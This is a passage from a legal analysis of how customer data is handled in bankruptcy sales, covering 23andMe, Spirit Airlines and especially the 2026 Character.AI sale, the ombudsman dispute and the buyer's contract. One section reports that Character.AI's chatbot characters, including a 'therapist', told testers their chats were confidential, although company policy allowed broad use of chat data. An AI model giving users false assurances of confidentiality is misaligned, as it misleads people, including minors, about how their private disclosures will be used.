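Walsh, who knew of no earlier ruling on the question, rejected this argument. He read the rule as an extra limit on a company's power to sell, so a company that satisfies it must still obey every other limit. If a state barred businesses from selling customer information to convicted identity thieves, then under 23andMe's theory a bankrupt company with a loose privacy policy could still sell to them. Walsh doubted that Congress had meant to allow that through part of one sentence in the statute.

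The company also responded by restructuring the deal. It would transfer the data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that neither step needed customers' consent. A wholly owned subsidiary was not a separate "person" or "third party" in the sense the statutes intended. If it were, a testing company could not reorganize itself without asking every customer. Selling the subsidiary did not need consent either, because the statutes did not regulate who owned a testing company. The deal therefore involved a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense".

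This part of the opinion is open to criticism because it apparently lets a company avoid a consent law by first putting the data in a subsidiary. Walsh acknowledged that a direct sale to TTAM would have engaged the consent laws much more directly, although customers would have ended up in the same position. But he limited the exception to transfers that keep the business going with no adverse effect on customers, and said it would not cover moving genetic data to an affiliate that markets drugs.

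### What the court adopted and what it refused

Walsh approved the sale on 27 June 2025. The terms are in the court's *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors’ Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025). Set against Richards's main recommendations, the result was as follows:

| Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| Get each customer's consent before the transfer | Refused |
| Let the buyer hold the data but not use it without consent | Refused |
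| Notify customers and remind them that they can delete their data | Adopted |
| Bind the buyer to keep or improve on existing privacy protections | Adopted |
| Forbid uses that conflict with customers' best interests | Refused |
| Delete the data of dead or long-inactive customers | Refused, but commended to TTAM |

The judge gave three reasons for refusing to require consent. First, the sale changed little for customers, who would be dealing with the same business, employees and privacy policy under a familiar leader. Second, TTAM might abandon the purchase if it could use only the data of people who answered an email. Third, the company could avoid a consent requirement by making TTAM its owner through a reorganization plan, which did not need customers' consent. That would have taken months and cost perhaps $20 million, and TTAM's extra privacy promises would not have applied.

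He objected to a best-interests duty on practical grounds, asking who would decide what it required and who could enforce it. He suggested that Richards take the idea to Congress. He imposed no requirements concerning dead customers because he had too little evidence about the company's existing practice.

The terms TTAM did accept were substantial. It must follow 23andMe's privacy policy and must always let customers delete their data. Before using data in a new way, it must tell the people affected and get their consent where the law requires it. It may not share personal information with insurance companies. Outside auditors must check its security every year, and state regulators can ask for a summary. The audits provide some of the oversight after the sale that an ombudsman can't.

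It is unclear how much of this Richards achieved. Walsh noted that TTAM's concessions had made some of Richards's recommendations unnecessary, but the states were also pressing for concessions at the time. Some states got more by negotiating than the others did by litigating. On 19 June, TTAM improved its terms for residents of 28 states and the District of Columbia only. Alaska also secured a limited opt-in. TTAM could not disclose data to anyone from Alaskans who had not already agreed to take part in research, unless they gave informed consent within 12 months.

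California appealed and asked to pause the sale during the appeal. Walsh refused, and so did a district judge in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*. By the June hearing, about 1.9 million customers had deleted their accounts, leaving some 13 million.

### Gotberg's testimony and the bills in Congress

On the day Richards filed his report, the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the case. One witness was Brook Gotberg, a bankruptcy scholar at Brigham Young University. In *Written Testimony of Brook Gotberg* (2025) she explained that a company that breaks its privacy policy gives its customers a claim against it, just as it gives a supplier a claim by failing to pay a bill. If a sale of data would break the policy, creditors can recover more only if customers lose privacy. The law gives the two groups' claims equal priority.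 (Creditors with collateral, and a few others such as employees owed wages, come first.)

Equal rank helps customers less than it seems to, because nobody knows what a lost secret is worth in dollars, whereas a supplier can present an invoice. Gotberg noted that ombudsmen don't usually try to estimate that value. She proposed that Congress fix the damages for breaking a privacy policy so that judges could compare them with the sale price. If the damages were high enough, the sale would no longer be worth making.

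This conflict was complicated in 23andMe's case because its main creditors were current and former customers whose data the hackers had stolen. The sale put their privacy at risk, but it was also their best hope of compensation.

Gotberg advised Congress against any restriction that applied only in bankruptcy. She argued that a struggling company would sell its data privately to avoid it, with no judge and no public notice. Her argument is persuasive for a company that only needs cash, but less so for one like Character.AI, whose potential buyers wanted the protection from past liabilities that a bankruptcy sale gives.

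Three senators had already proposed the kind of law she opposed. John Cornyn, Amy Klobuchar and Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Don't Sell My DNA Act* (2025) on 22 May 2025. It would add genetic information to the Bankruptcy Code's definition of PII, bar courts from approving a sale of that information unless every person affected had consented in writing after the bankruptcy began, and require the deletion of any that was not sold. If the act had been law, Walsh's main reasons for not requiring consent would not have mattered, at least in a section 363 sale.

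Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ben Cline introduced a House version on 17 July. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *Don't Sell My DNA Act*, still listed the Senate bill as introduced. Neither bill would help chatbot users, because both deal only with genetic information.

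### CareerBuilder, Monster and Spirit Airlines

The U.S. Trustee has also appointed ombudsmen in much smaller sales. In July 2025 the office chose Alan Chapell, of the firm Chapell & Associates, to review the sale of CareerBuilder + Monster, a bankrupt online recruitment company. Bloomberg Law's *Privacy Reviewer Will Monitor CareerBuilder + Monster Asset Sale* (2025) reported that the company proposed to sell its job boards to a firm called JobGet for $7 million. The case was in the Delaware bankruptcy court, where Character.AI filed 15 months later. The appointment weakens the argument that only cases as large as 23andMe's need an ombudsman.

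A sale by Spirit Airlines raised a question closer to the one about Character.AI's chats, because the buyer wanted an archive of private messages to train AI. The airline stopped flying in May 2026. In August, Google won the auction for the airline's internal records by bidding $10 million, while the AI recruiting company Mercor bid $7.5 million, as Fortune (2026) reported. The records included about 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program, but not the airline's 97.5 million passenger profiles.

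Google said it would receive no personally identifiable information and agreed that a court-appointed ombudsman would oversee the removal of identifying details before the transfer. The flight attendants' union still objected because the sale agreement addressed consumers' privacy but did not mention employees, according to *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026). Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji are lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which filed a brief supporting the union. The omission follows the Bankruptcy Code, whose definition of personally identifiable information covers customers' information and would not normally include an email from a flight attendant to a supervisor.

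In October, 121 members of Congress urged the two companies to halt the deal. They doubted that removing names would protect the employees. Sydney Saubestre had similar doubts about whether it would protect the users in Character.AI's chats.

The union withdrew its objection on 9 November in return for better terms, which Smalley (2026) describes in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. Google agreed to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. An independent assessor, chosen with the union, would check the de-identified data, and Google promised not to try to re-identify anyone. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a startup that sells privacy products, told Smalley that the risk remained, because each time someone copies, licenses or steals such a dataset there is another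 chance to connect the details. He has a commercial interest in this warning, but the lawmakers had made much the same point.

### What the parties in the Character.AI case could use

Character.AI could cite Walsh's opinion for a narrow reading of the 2005 rule. He held that only the formal privacy policy in effect on the day a company files for bankruptcy counts, regardless of what else the company has told customers over the years. He wrote that 23andMe may not have needed an ombudsman on that reading. A buyer of the platform could also cite his reasons for not requiring customers' consent.

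But those reasons apply less well to Character.AI. 23andMe kept the same staff and a familiar leader, and nobody new was to see its customers' data. Disney has taken on most of Character.AI's staff, so whoever buys the platform will probably have to give new people access to the chats.

The U.S. Trustee and the states could also cite the same opinion to show that a permissive privacy policy does not exempt a bankrupt company from state law, and that a judge may appoint an ombudsman even when the rule doesn't require one. Walsh said he might well have done so over 23andMe's objection, because the case was prominent and the data sensitive. The Trustee and the states could also copy terms from the seven questions and the sale order, including permanent deletion rights and yearly audits. But the states' best argument in St. Louis was based on statutes written for genetic data. For chats they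 would have to rely mostly on more general laws, and Richards had found that some of those make exceptions for bankruptcy.

None of this binds Judge Shannon in Delaware. The 23andMe sale order states that its findings on customer data "are of no precedential value". The opinion doesn't include that sentence, so lawyers can still quote Walsh's reasoning to try to persuade another judge.

The Spirit settlement takes a different approach: the buyer receives messages only after someone has removed the identifying details and an independent assessor has checked the result. The settlement came one day before objections to the Character.AI sale were due. The flight attendants had a union to negotiate for them, whereas Character.AI's users depend on public officials and consumer groups. The approach would also suit only some buyers. A company can train AI on chats without knowing who wrote them,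 but to keep the platform running it has to match each conversation to the right user.

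## The request for an ombudsman and the company's reply, October 2026

On 14 October 2026, two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice warning the court, the company and any buyer of "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues" that a sale would have to address. The states reserved the right to object later and to ask for an ombudsman, but the notice itself was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection. According to Rijo, they said they were writing so early partly because bankruptcy cases move quickly. The company was proposing to finish the sale within six weeks.

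### The states' nine conditions

The states set nine conditions for anyone who bought the platform or its data. As Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarizes them, the states wanted:

1. age checks that do not rely only on the birth dates users declare;
2. restrictions on minors' open-ended chats;
3. the removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers;
4. safeguards for users in crisis;
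5. a privacy program;
6. advertising opt-outs that cover a user's whole account and not just one device;
7. no training or fine-tuning of AI models on chats "beyond the uses to which consumers and parents validly consented";
8. a chance for all users to delete their data before any sale;
9. an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether the characters are human.

Age checks and crisis safeguards would matter only to a buyer that kept the chatbots running. A buyer that wanted the chats to train its own models would care more about the limit on training and the requirement to let users delete their data. Deletion was also the most urgent condition, because Character.AI would have to offer it before the sale closed. The company had told users they could delete their accounts, but people who had stopped using the platform might never have seen the message.

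The conditions were binding only if a buyer accepted them or the judge wrote them into the sale order. The states' leverage came from their power to enforce consumer protection law against the platform's next operator, a power that even a free-and-clear sale would leave intact. The states announced their terms before anyone had bid, which let buyers allow for the cost but may also have put some of them off.

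The states had tried and failed to reach an agreement with the company before the bankruptcy. They did not trust its voluntary changes. Its ban on open-ended chat for minors applied only to users it correctly identified as minors, and did not cover a feature called Stories. The states added that the ban "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser".

The states also doubted the company's records of which users were children. They argued that it had probably filed a significant amount of children's data as adults' data because it lacked adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025. If so, a buyer could not protect minors just by leaving out the 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18. That count, taken from Kentucky's lawsuit, also stops at 13 March 2025, so it misses every account opened since.

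### What the chatbots promised

In the notice, the states cited the "therapist" character's promise of privacy to the consumer groups' testers, who had asked, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" The U.S. Trustee cited it too in the objection of 27 October. Another reply, which Smalley quotes from the objection, began "Not without your explicit permission" and called the chat "a safe, confidential space".

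These replies came from a language model playing characters and were not company policy. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) had itself pointed this out in an earlier complaint about mental-health chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's services, explaining that the people who create the characters have very little control over what the model writes. It added that neither service offered confidentiality, and that both companies made it "crystal clear" in their terms and privacy policies that they could use chats for many purposes.

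The replies are also weaker evidence than their appearance in several documents suggests. The U.S. Trustee took them from the states, which had drawn on the consumer groups' work, so the objection doesn't independently confirm them. A few exchanges also can't show how often characters make such promises.

The characters' replies probably don't count as a "policy" under the 2005 bankruptcy rule either. In the 23andMe case, Judge Walsh refused to count even the company's own website assurances, and a character's improvised reply is further from a formal policy than those were. The replies matter more under consumer protection law, where a court may ask what an ordinary customer would have believed. The company chose to offer a product that could give such answers, and a user who asked a direct question and got a clear answer had some reason to believe it, particularly if the user was 14.

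### The U.S. Trustee's objection

On 27 October, the U.S. Trustee objected to the company's motion to set the auction rules. The objection's main claim was that a sale of customer data "cannot be approved absent the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman". Bot Mutiny quotes the arguments for this claim.

The U.S. Trustee first argued that the company was offering customer data for sale with its platform, even though Disney's licence excluded that data. The Trustee therefore saw the lack of a bid for the platform as no reason to delay appointing an ombudsman.

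The proposed timetable strengthens this argument. The company wanted bids by 20 November and a sale hearing on 24 November. An ombudsman must be in place at least seven days before the hearing, which meant by 17 November. Waiting until bids were due to see whether anyone wanted the data would have missed that deadline by three days.

The privacy policy's business-transfer clause allows the company to "disclose" information in connection with a sale. The U.S. Trustee called the clause "ambiguous" because it did not mention selling or transferring PII. Smalley reported this criticism, and also wrote in her own words that the policy permits a transfer if the company is sold. Her paraphrase adopts the company's side of the dispute, since the clause as Bot Mutiny quotes it contains only the word "disclose".

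The U.S. Trustee also pointed out that the company had revised the policy on 1 July 2026, while it was "apparently actively seeking to sell its assets". By then it had been looking for a buyer or new financing for almost a year. The timing suggests that it may have loosened its promises to users just before it needed to break them.

The disputed wording predates the July revision, although that revision may have changed other parts of the policy. A community digest, *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, found a version dated 27 August 2025 whose business-transfer clause already allowed the company to "disclose certain information" in a sale of its assets. This doesn't fully clear the company, because it hired an investment bank to look for a buyer that same month. Only versions from before August 2025 can show what it promised users when it had no sale in mind.

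The U.S. Trustee therefore asked the company to put its earlier policies on the record. It also asked the company to show whether each version had told users that their data might change hands in a sale or reorganization, how it had told users about changes, and whether it had given them enough notice. The request was modest, since the company had the documents and could have produced them with little effort. Producing them would also have helped former users, since someone who left in 2024 had no reason to read a policy from July 2026.

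Last, the U.S. Trustee argued that an ombudsman was needed because of the data itself, above all minors' data, health and demographic data, and "any information users would reasonably expect to be private". The ombudsman would check that a sale of such data complied with the policy, users' opt-outs and the law. Here the U.S. Trustee was appealing to the judge's discretion, as it had done successfully in the Celsius case. Unlike the argument about "disclose", this one did not depend on finding a promise that the sale would break.

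Children's data raises a difficulty that Celsius did not have. The company relies on a policy that users accepted when they signed up, but the law usually lets minors back out of agreements that would bind an adult. A child's acceptance of the policy is therefore a weak basis for selling a record of the child's private conversations.

### The company's reply

The company answered the same day, arguing that the policy in effect on the filing date permitted it to sell and transfer users' data and that the sale therefore needed no ombudsman. 23andMe and Celsius had started from much the same position, but an ombudsman was appointed in both cases.

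The company also pointed out that Disney was buying no personally identifiable information. This was true, and the U.S. Trustee had accepted it, but it applied only to Disney's part of the sale. It gave the judge a reason to let the Disney deal proceed while the parties argued about the rest, since the objection did not require an ombudsman to review a licence that included no customer data.

The company then wrote that it was operating under substantial liquidity constraints and could not support a much longer process. An ombudsman's fee would hardly have affected its liquidity. At its August rate, the company was losing between $260,000 and $300,000 a day, so the median fee in Bradley's sample, $13,876, would have equaled a little over an hour of losses. Even the $127,000 that the Celsius ombudsman charged would have equaled less than half a day of losses.

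Delay would have cost the company far more than the ombudsman's fee. In the 23andMe case, the ombudsman filed his report about six weeks after the company agreed to the appointment. Six weeks from 30 October would have been 11 December, well after the hearing that Character.AI wanted. Most ombudsmen work much faster, often within days, but they tend to write the kind of report that Bradley criticizes. The shortage of cash was a reason to appoint someone at once, so the review could take place while the bank looked for buyers. The company's resistance made a late or superficial review more likely.

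The company was already negotiating with the U.S. Trustee and was willing to consent to an ombudsman "under appropriate circumstances," which left room to bargain over when the ombudsman would start and what he or she would examine. A bid for the platform was the most obvious circumstance that might qualify.

The company also said in its reply that it did not share the content of chats for advertising, and that users in the United Kingdom and the European Union could opt out of having their data used to train models. Neither statement met the states' conditions. The first did not rule out the company's own use of chats for advertising, and users in the United States, whom the attorneys general represent, had no such right to opt out of training.

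### The business-transfer clause under each reading

If an unrelated company had offered in October to buy the whole platform, including accounts and chats, whether the law required an ombudsman would have depended mainly on the business-transfer clause. The clause begins "We may disclose certain information" and covers mergers, financings, acquisitions and any "sale of company assets", during negotiations and at closing.

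The company can point to the word "closing". The buyer pays and takes the assets at closing, so a clause about disclosing information at the closing of an asset sale seems to let the buyer have that information. A business can hardly give a buyer its customer records without disclosing them.

The U.S. Trustee can reply that disclosing records is different from transferring them. A bidder often looks at a sample of a company's records to value them, then returns or destroys the sample. The company has disclosed those records but not transferred them. Character.AI could easily have written "sell" or "transfer" if it had meant a permanent handover. The phrase "certain information" is also vague. A user might take it to mean account details and payment records, not two years of conversation with a chatbot playing a therapist. 23andMe was clearer in its policy, where it warned customers that a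 sale of the company might include their data.

The statute's five questions then come out as follows:

| Question | If "disclose" includes a sale | If "disclose" excludes a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company's policy prohibit transfers to outsiders? | No, so the rule does not apply | Perhaps, by implication |
| Was the policy in effect on 12 October? | Yes, the July version was | Yes, the July version was |
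| Is the sale consistent with it? | Yes | No |
| Must there be an ombudsman and a hearing on the data? | No, though the judge may still order an ombudsman | Yes |
| Would the sale break another law? | The buyer and seller must still obey other laws | The court must consider any showing that it would |

The second column has a weakness that the argument about "disclose" doesn't fix. The rule applies only to a policy that prohibits transfers. If the clause doesn't permit a sale, the policy might still not prohibit one, because it might not address sales at all. The U.S. Trustee would have to argue that a policy listing the circumstances in which a company may disclose data implicitly forbids disclosure in all others. That is a reasonable way to read a promise of privacy, and courts often interpret unclear wording against whoever wrote it, but it requires one more step than the company's reading.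 Bot Mutiny had already concluded in October that Character.AI's policy made no promise of the kind the rule protects.

An express promise not to sell data would fill the gap. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported in late November that the attorneys general had since accused the company of making one. If the promise was part of the policy in force on 12 October, the answer to the first question could change from "perhaps" to "yes", and the sale would need an ombudsman.

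The company could answer that a specific clause about business transfers overrides a general promise not to sell. It could also say that "sell" in a privacy policy means trading data with advertisers and data brokers. The definition in California's main privacy statute supports this reading, because it excludes data that passes to a buyer taking over all or part of a business, including in bankruptcy. A buyer that wanted the chats but did not intend to run the platform would not clearly fit that exclusion.

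Under Walsh's reading in the 23andMe case, the company's promise is irrelevant to the first question if it appeared only on a help page, in a blog post or in a version of the policy that the company later replaced. An old promise could still matter to the last question, because the FTC has warned companies against quietly loosening their privacy policies and then using data in new ways. Earlier versions are therefore worth putting on the record, even if only the latest one decides whether the rule applies.

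Based on the clause alone, the company's reading of the 2005 rule is better. But judges may appoint an ombudsman without finding that the rule requires one, so the U.S. Trustee has the better argument about what a careful judge should do. The claim that a sale "cannot be approved" without an ombudsman goes beyond the statute unless the policy prohibits the sale.

### Whether a chat is personally identifiable information

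The rule also applies only to PII, as the Bankruptcy Code defines it. An imaginary user, Maya Jones, might sign up with her name and email address and spend a year talking to a "therapist" character.

Her account record is clearly PII, because a name and an email address are on the Code's list and she provided them to obtain a service for personal use. Any buyer of the accounts would therefore be buying PII, even if a court ruled that the chats were not PII.

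Now suppose she writes, "I haven't slept since the divorce." Like the telescope purchase, this sentence is PII only on the broad reading of the definition, which covers it because the company stores it under her email address. The phrase "will result in contacting or identifying" favors the seller's narrow reading, since "will" requires more than a possibility and nobody could find her from that sentence alone.

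A home address is on the list, but it counts only if the customer provides it "in connection with" obtaining a product or service. If a user types her address during a role-play, the company could argue that she had already obtained the service when she opened her account. She could answer that the service is conversation, so typing is how she obtains it. Her argument seems better, though it would leave the company with the hard task of finding every address in a year of role-play and personal disclosures.

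She might also write that her brother has been arrested. He gave the company nothing and may never have heard of it. The list does not cover him, because it is limited to people who provided their own details to get something from the company. The chats could embarrass many people like him, and an ombudsman who looked only at PII would have no reason to consider them.

If the buyer planned to keep the platform running, the sale would include PII because it would include the accounts, and these distinctions would affect only what protections applied to the chats. They matter much more if the buyer wanted only text for training AI. Character.AI could then remove the names and email addresses and argue that no PII was left, much as Google said it would receive none from Spirit Airlines. If the court accepted the narrow reading, the 2005 rule would not apply to the sale, even though a determined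 reader might still work out who some of the writers were.

The U.S. Trustee seems to have seen that chats might not count as PII. In the objection, the U.S. Trustee asked for an ombudsman for both PII "as defined by the Code" and "other sensitive personal information", which avoided having to prove that a chat was PII. But the statute's mandatory protection covers only PII, so for everything else the U.S. Trustee was relying on the judge's discretion.

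### The case for asking users

Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought that neither reading of the policy gave users enough protection. She told Smalley that the company reserves the right to disclose data in a sale, whether or not users expect their most private conversations to be an asset. She said users accept a policy long before anyone thinks of selling the company, and "that agreement shouldn't be the only protection for their most private conversations". She argued that, at a minimum, users' data should go to a buyer only if they opt in.

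Saubestre's argument is mostly about timing. Someone who signs up for a chatbot can't know who will own it in three years or what that owner will want, but can know both if asked during the sale. She also noted that a buyer would at first have to follow the old privacy policy but could change its practices if users agreed, and that some might agree for an incentive. So opt-in consent at the time of sale would protect people only if the buyer could not later obtain broader consent by offering, say, a free month's subscription.

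Buyers have resisted opt-in requirements because few people respond. Barnes & Noble made this argument in the Borders case, and Judge Walsh accepted a similar one from 23andMe. The argument is weaker for Character.AI, which still has millions of active users and could require them to answer an opt-in question the next time they opened the app. Borders had closed and could reach its customers only by writing to them, and a DNA-testing customer may have no reason to log in for years.

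Most of the people who didn't answer would be former users. A buyer running the platform would lose little without their chats, since former users were not bringing in revenue, but a buyer that wanted the archive for training would lose a great deal. So an opt-in rule would most hurt buyers whose plans users are least likely to have foreseen.

Opt-in consent would still have flaws. A user who has spent months with a character might agree to anything to keep it, especially after the company has warned that it may shut the platform down. Children could not give valid consent on their own, and the company wouldn't know to ask a parent if the account had a false birth date. The U.S. Trustee did not make opt-in consent a condition in the passages that Bot Mutiny and Smalley quote. The objection left such questions to the ombudsman.

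### The states' support and the hearing of 30 October

On 29 October the 39 states and the District of Columbia joined the U.S. Trustee's objection in full. Two weeks earlier they had only reserved the right to seek an ombudsman, but now they told the court that one was necessary if the company sold anything that might hold users' personal information. *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman* (Rijo, 2026) reports that their argument took up two paragraphs. They added to the Trustee's objection that the company's motion did not make it "readily apparent" that it wanted to sell the entire platform as well as the Disney licence. Ordinary users were unlikely to have understood this if 40 government law offices found it unclear.

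Eleven states did not join the filing, including Texas, which had led the states' demand for an ombudsman in the 23andMe case. Florida was also absent, although the company said the state had separately joined the notice of 14 October.

Reports give several dates and totals for what "the states" filed, mainly because there was more than one filing:

| Date | Filing | States taking part |
|---|---|---|
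| 14 October | Notice with the nine conditions | 39 and D.C. |
| 23 October | Objection to the auction rules | 31 and D.C. |
| 28 October | Eight more states join that objection | 39 and D.C. in all |
| 29 October | Support for the U.S. Trustee's request for an ombudsman | 39 and D.C. |

The notice was filed on 14 October, though some sources seem to put it on 15 October because they published their accounts that day. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), a press release dated 15 October, places the filing on the previous day. Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) is itself dated 14 October. The totals of 40 and 32 attorneys general include the District of Columbia, which headlines sometimes count as a state.

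The states' objection of 23 October was financial rather than about privacy. They argued that the minimum rival bid of $21.7 million would shut out offers that were better for creditors than Disney's. Rijo (2026) explains in *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* that the company would keep $5.5 million of Disney's early payment whoever won. A rival therefore had to cover only the remaining $14.5 million of Disney's price, plus Disney's $700,000 fee, so any bid above about $15.2 million would leave the estate better off. Eight more states joined five days later, matching the number that had signed the notice but not the original objection, which brought the total back to 39.

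All these disputes came before Judge Shannon on 30 October, at the hearing on the auction rules. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he indicated he would overrule the objections and that he signed the order on 4 November. According to a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, quoted in the community digest, he did not require the company to engage an ombudsman but "strongly encourage[d]" it to consider doing so. Since the U.S. Trustee would make any appointment, he was probably urging the company to stop opposing one.

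Judges have differed on whether to order the appointment of an ombudsman at this stage of a case. In September 2025 another company in the Delaware bankruptcy court, the online furniture retailer Walker Edison, won approval of its auction rules, and the judge declined to appoint an ombudsman (Zigterman, 2025, *Furniture Co. Avoids Privacy Ombudsman For Ch. 11 Auction*). In a different case, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York approved the bidding rules and, in the same opinion, told the U.S. Trustee to appoint an ombudsman promptly. Walker Edison was a weak precedent for refusing in this case because a furniture retailer's customer list is much less sensitive than a year of someone's conversations.

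The decision of 30 October settled how the auction would run but left the question of whether the company could sell users' data for the sale hearing. The new timetable also eased the time pressure behind the U.S. Trustee's request. With the hearing set to begin on 3 December, the last day to appoint an ombudsman became 26 November, two days after bids were due on 24 November instead of three days before the bid deadline. The court acted sooner than that, and by 18 November Oregon's attorney general was announcing a court-appointed monitor for the data, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

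## The platform contract and the ombudsman's appointment, November 2026

Judge Shannon's order of 4 November, which the company's lawyers drafted, set deadlines for everyone in the case. Rijo compared the version they submitted on 3 November with their draft of 27 October and found that most of the changes were to the calendar.

| Step | First proposed | Order of 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Bids due | 20 November | 24 November |
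| Auction | 23 November | 1 December |
| Sale hearing | 24 November | 3 and 4 December |

Bidders gained only four days, but the time to study the bids between the deadline and the hearing grew from four days to nine. It grew to 13 when the hearing moved to 7 and 8 December, the dates given in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

The company had until Saturday 14 November to name a stalking horse bidder for the assets outside Disney's licence, and objections to its choice were due by 9 p.m. on Wednesday 18 November. If nobody objected, the choice would take effect without a hearing. Objections to the sale itself were due at 4 p.m. that day, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. The company named its bidder on the last permitted day, which left opponents four days to object, starting with a weekend.

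The lawyers also removed a clause that would have counted creditors' silence as agreement to the sale. Consent is one of the grounds on which the Bankruptcy Code allows a company to sell an asset free of someone's interest in it, so people could have lost their rights by staying silent. Customers have a claim against a company that breaks its privacy policy, so some users may be creditors without knowing it, and few of them follow a bankruptcy docket.

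The draft order rejected the objections to the auction rules "with prejudice", which stops the objectors from making the same arguments about those rules again. These included the U.S. Trustee's objection of 27 October, which had asked for an ombudsman. The Trustee formally lost on that motion but could still ask for an ombudsman in opposing an actual sale of data, and such a sale was soon proposed.

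### The template of 5 November

The day after the order, the company filed a 48-page template for the contract that a buyer of the remaining assets would sign. Rijo found almost every commercial term blank, including the buyer's name, the price, the deposit and the list of assets. The lawyers had filled in the terms that protected the company, under which a buyer would take everything "as is" and have almost no right to complain after closing.

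Sale contracts often let a buyer withdraw if the business suffers a "material adverse effect", meaning a serious loss of value between signing and closing. The template's definition of this term excluded statements, filings, objections and investigations by attorneys general, so a buyer could not withdraw because of them. The company had good reason to want the exclusion, since possible buyers had already turned it down over its legal troubles. The exclusion made it harder for the states to stop a sale, but it also gave a careful bidder a reason to find out what the states wanted before signing.

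None of the states' nine conditions appeared in the template. The seller had little reason to include them, because every duty it puts on a buyer lowers what the buyer will pay. The contract would also have been a poor place for most of them. Usually only the parties can enforce a contract, and soon after closing the seller would have little left except money for its creditors. A court can enforce its own sale order, so the states had more reason to care about the wording of that order.

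The company could have met one condition without a buyer's help by writing to every account holder and offering to delete their data. Sending the message would have cost little, but each deletion would have left less data to sell.

The template probably affected the price too. Bidders had 19 days to work out their offers from a form with no privacy duties, and they would see any duty the judge added later as a reason to pay less.

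### The choice of Smirks and Pangs

On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the stalking horse bidder for everything Disney had left behind. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over certain liabilities, including overdue payments on any contracts it assumed. If another bidder won, Smirks and Pangs would receive a break-up fee of $350,000, or 3.5% of the cash price, the same percentage Disney negotiated on its $20 million bid.

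*Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) lists the assets in the sale: the website and apps, all the AI models, the brand, nine patents, users' account information and chats, advertising and analytics data, and the accounts through which the company earns money from other firms' advertisements. The $10 million in cash is less than 50 cents for each of the 21 million US accounts, and that price also covers the models and the brand. The bid later rose to more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

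The assets also include records of users' consents, advertising opt-outs and age checks. Users benefit if these go with the chats, because a buyer that received the chats alone would not know who had refused personalized advertising or who had said they were 15. But the age records are only as reliable as the company's past checks, which the states thought inadequate, and a buyer could mistake a false birth date for a verified one.

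Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day, having been formed on 13 November according to Delaware's register of companies. The notice to the court did not name its owner, and the company told the court only that the buyer had no connection to it apart from the deal. Harrison Dupré reported that the company identified the investor later that month as Octave Advisors, a New York firm, after the judge made this a condition of approving the bid.

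Investors commonly set up a new company for a purchase to keep the risks of the purchased business away from their other assets. But a company formed the day before has no record of handling personal data by which users can judge it. It may also own little besides the platform, in which case a large fine or judgment could exceed its assets. The FTC had argued in the RadioShack case that the buyer's identity matters to customers, and for the first days after 14 November nobody outside the deal could assess the buyer.

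### The contract of 16 November

The two sides signed a 60-page contract on Monday 16 November, and the company filed it the same day. Anyone who wanted to oppose the choice of bidder had two days to read it. Kai McPheeters signed for Smirks and Pangs as "Authorized Signatory", a title that did not show who owned Smirks and Pangs. Both sides kept the right to change the terms.

*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) found that the signed version's terms on users went much further than the template's. Most of the additions protect the buyer.

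**The company's statements about its data.** In the contract, the company makes new "representations", formal statements of fact on which the buyer relies, about privacy consents, age checks, minors and its dealings with state attorneys general. The company also told the buyer that it kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents and policies applied to it. It limited that statement to "material respects". Jones takes the statement from the states' filings.

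A buyer asks for such statements because it cannot check millions of accounts itself. If it discovers before closing that an important statement is false, it can usually refuse to complete the purchase, so the seller has a reason to check its records before signing. Users are not parties to the contract and gain no rights from the statements. They do benefit indirectly, because the company has now committed itself in a public document to claims that the states and an ombudsman can test, for example by asking to see any records of consent it says it has.

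The representations lapse when the sale closes. This mainly helps the seller, which wants to pay its creditors without holding money back in case the buyer sues. The buyer accepts the risk that a representation is false and can offer less to account for it.

Suppose the new owner finds in February that 300,000 accounts listed as adults' belong to children. The representations have expired, so it can't recover any money from Character.AI under them. It still has to obey the law on children's data, so it has some reason to correct the error. But if it had found the error in early December, it could have renegotiated or withdrawn, and the judge would probably have heard about it. After closing, the owner could keep the discovery to itself unless a regulator asked.

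The buyer can refuse to complete the purchase unless a court order lets it receive the accounts and chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". This clause rules out the opt-in consent that Saubestre thought was the minimum, so the buyer could receive users' conversations without their agreement at the time of the sale. It still allows a deletion offer before closing, because that would let users leave without making the transfer depend on their consent.

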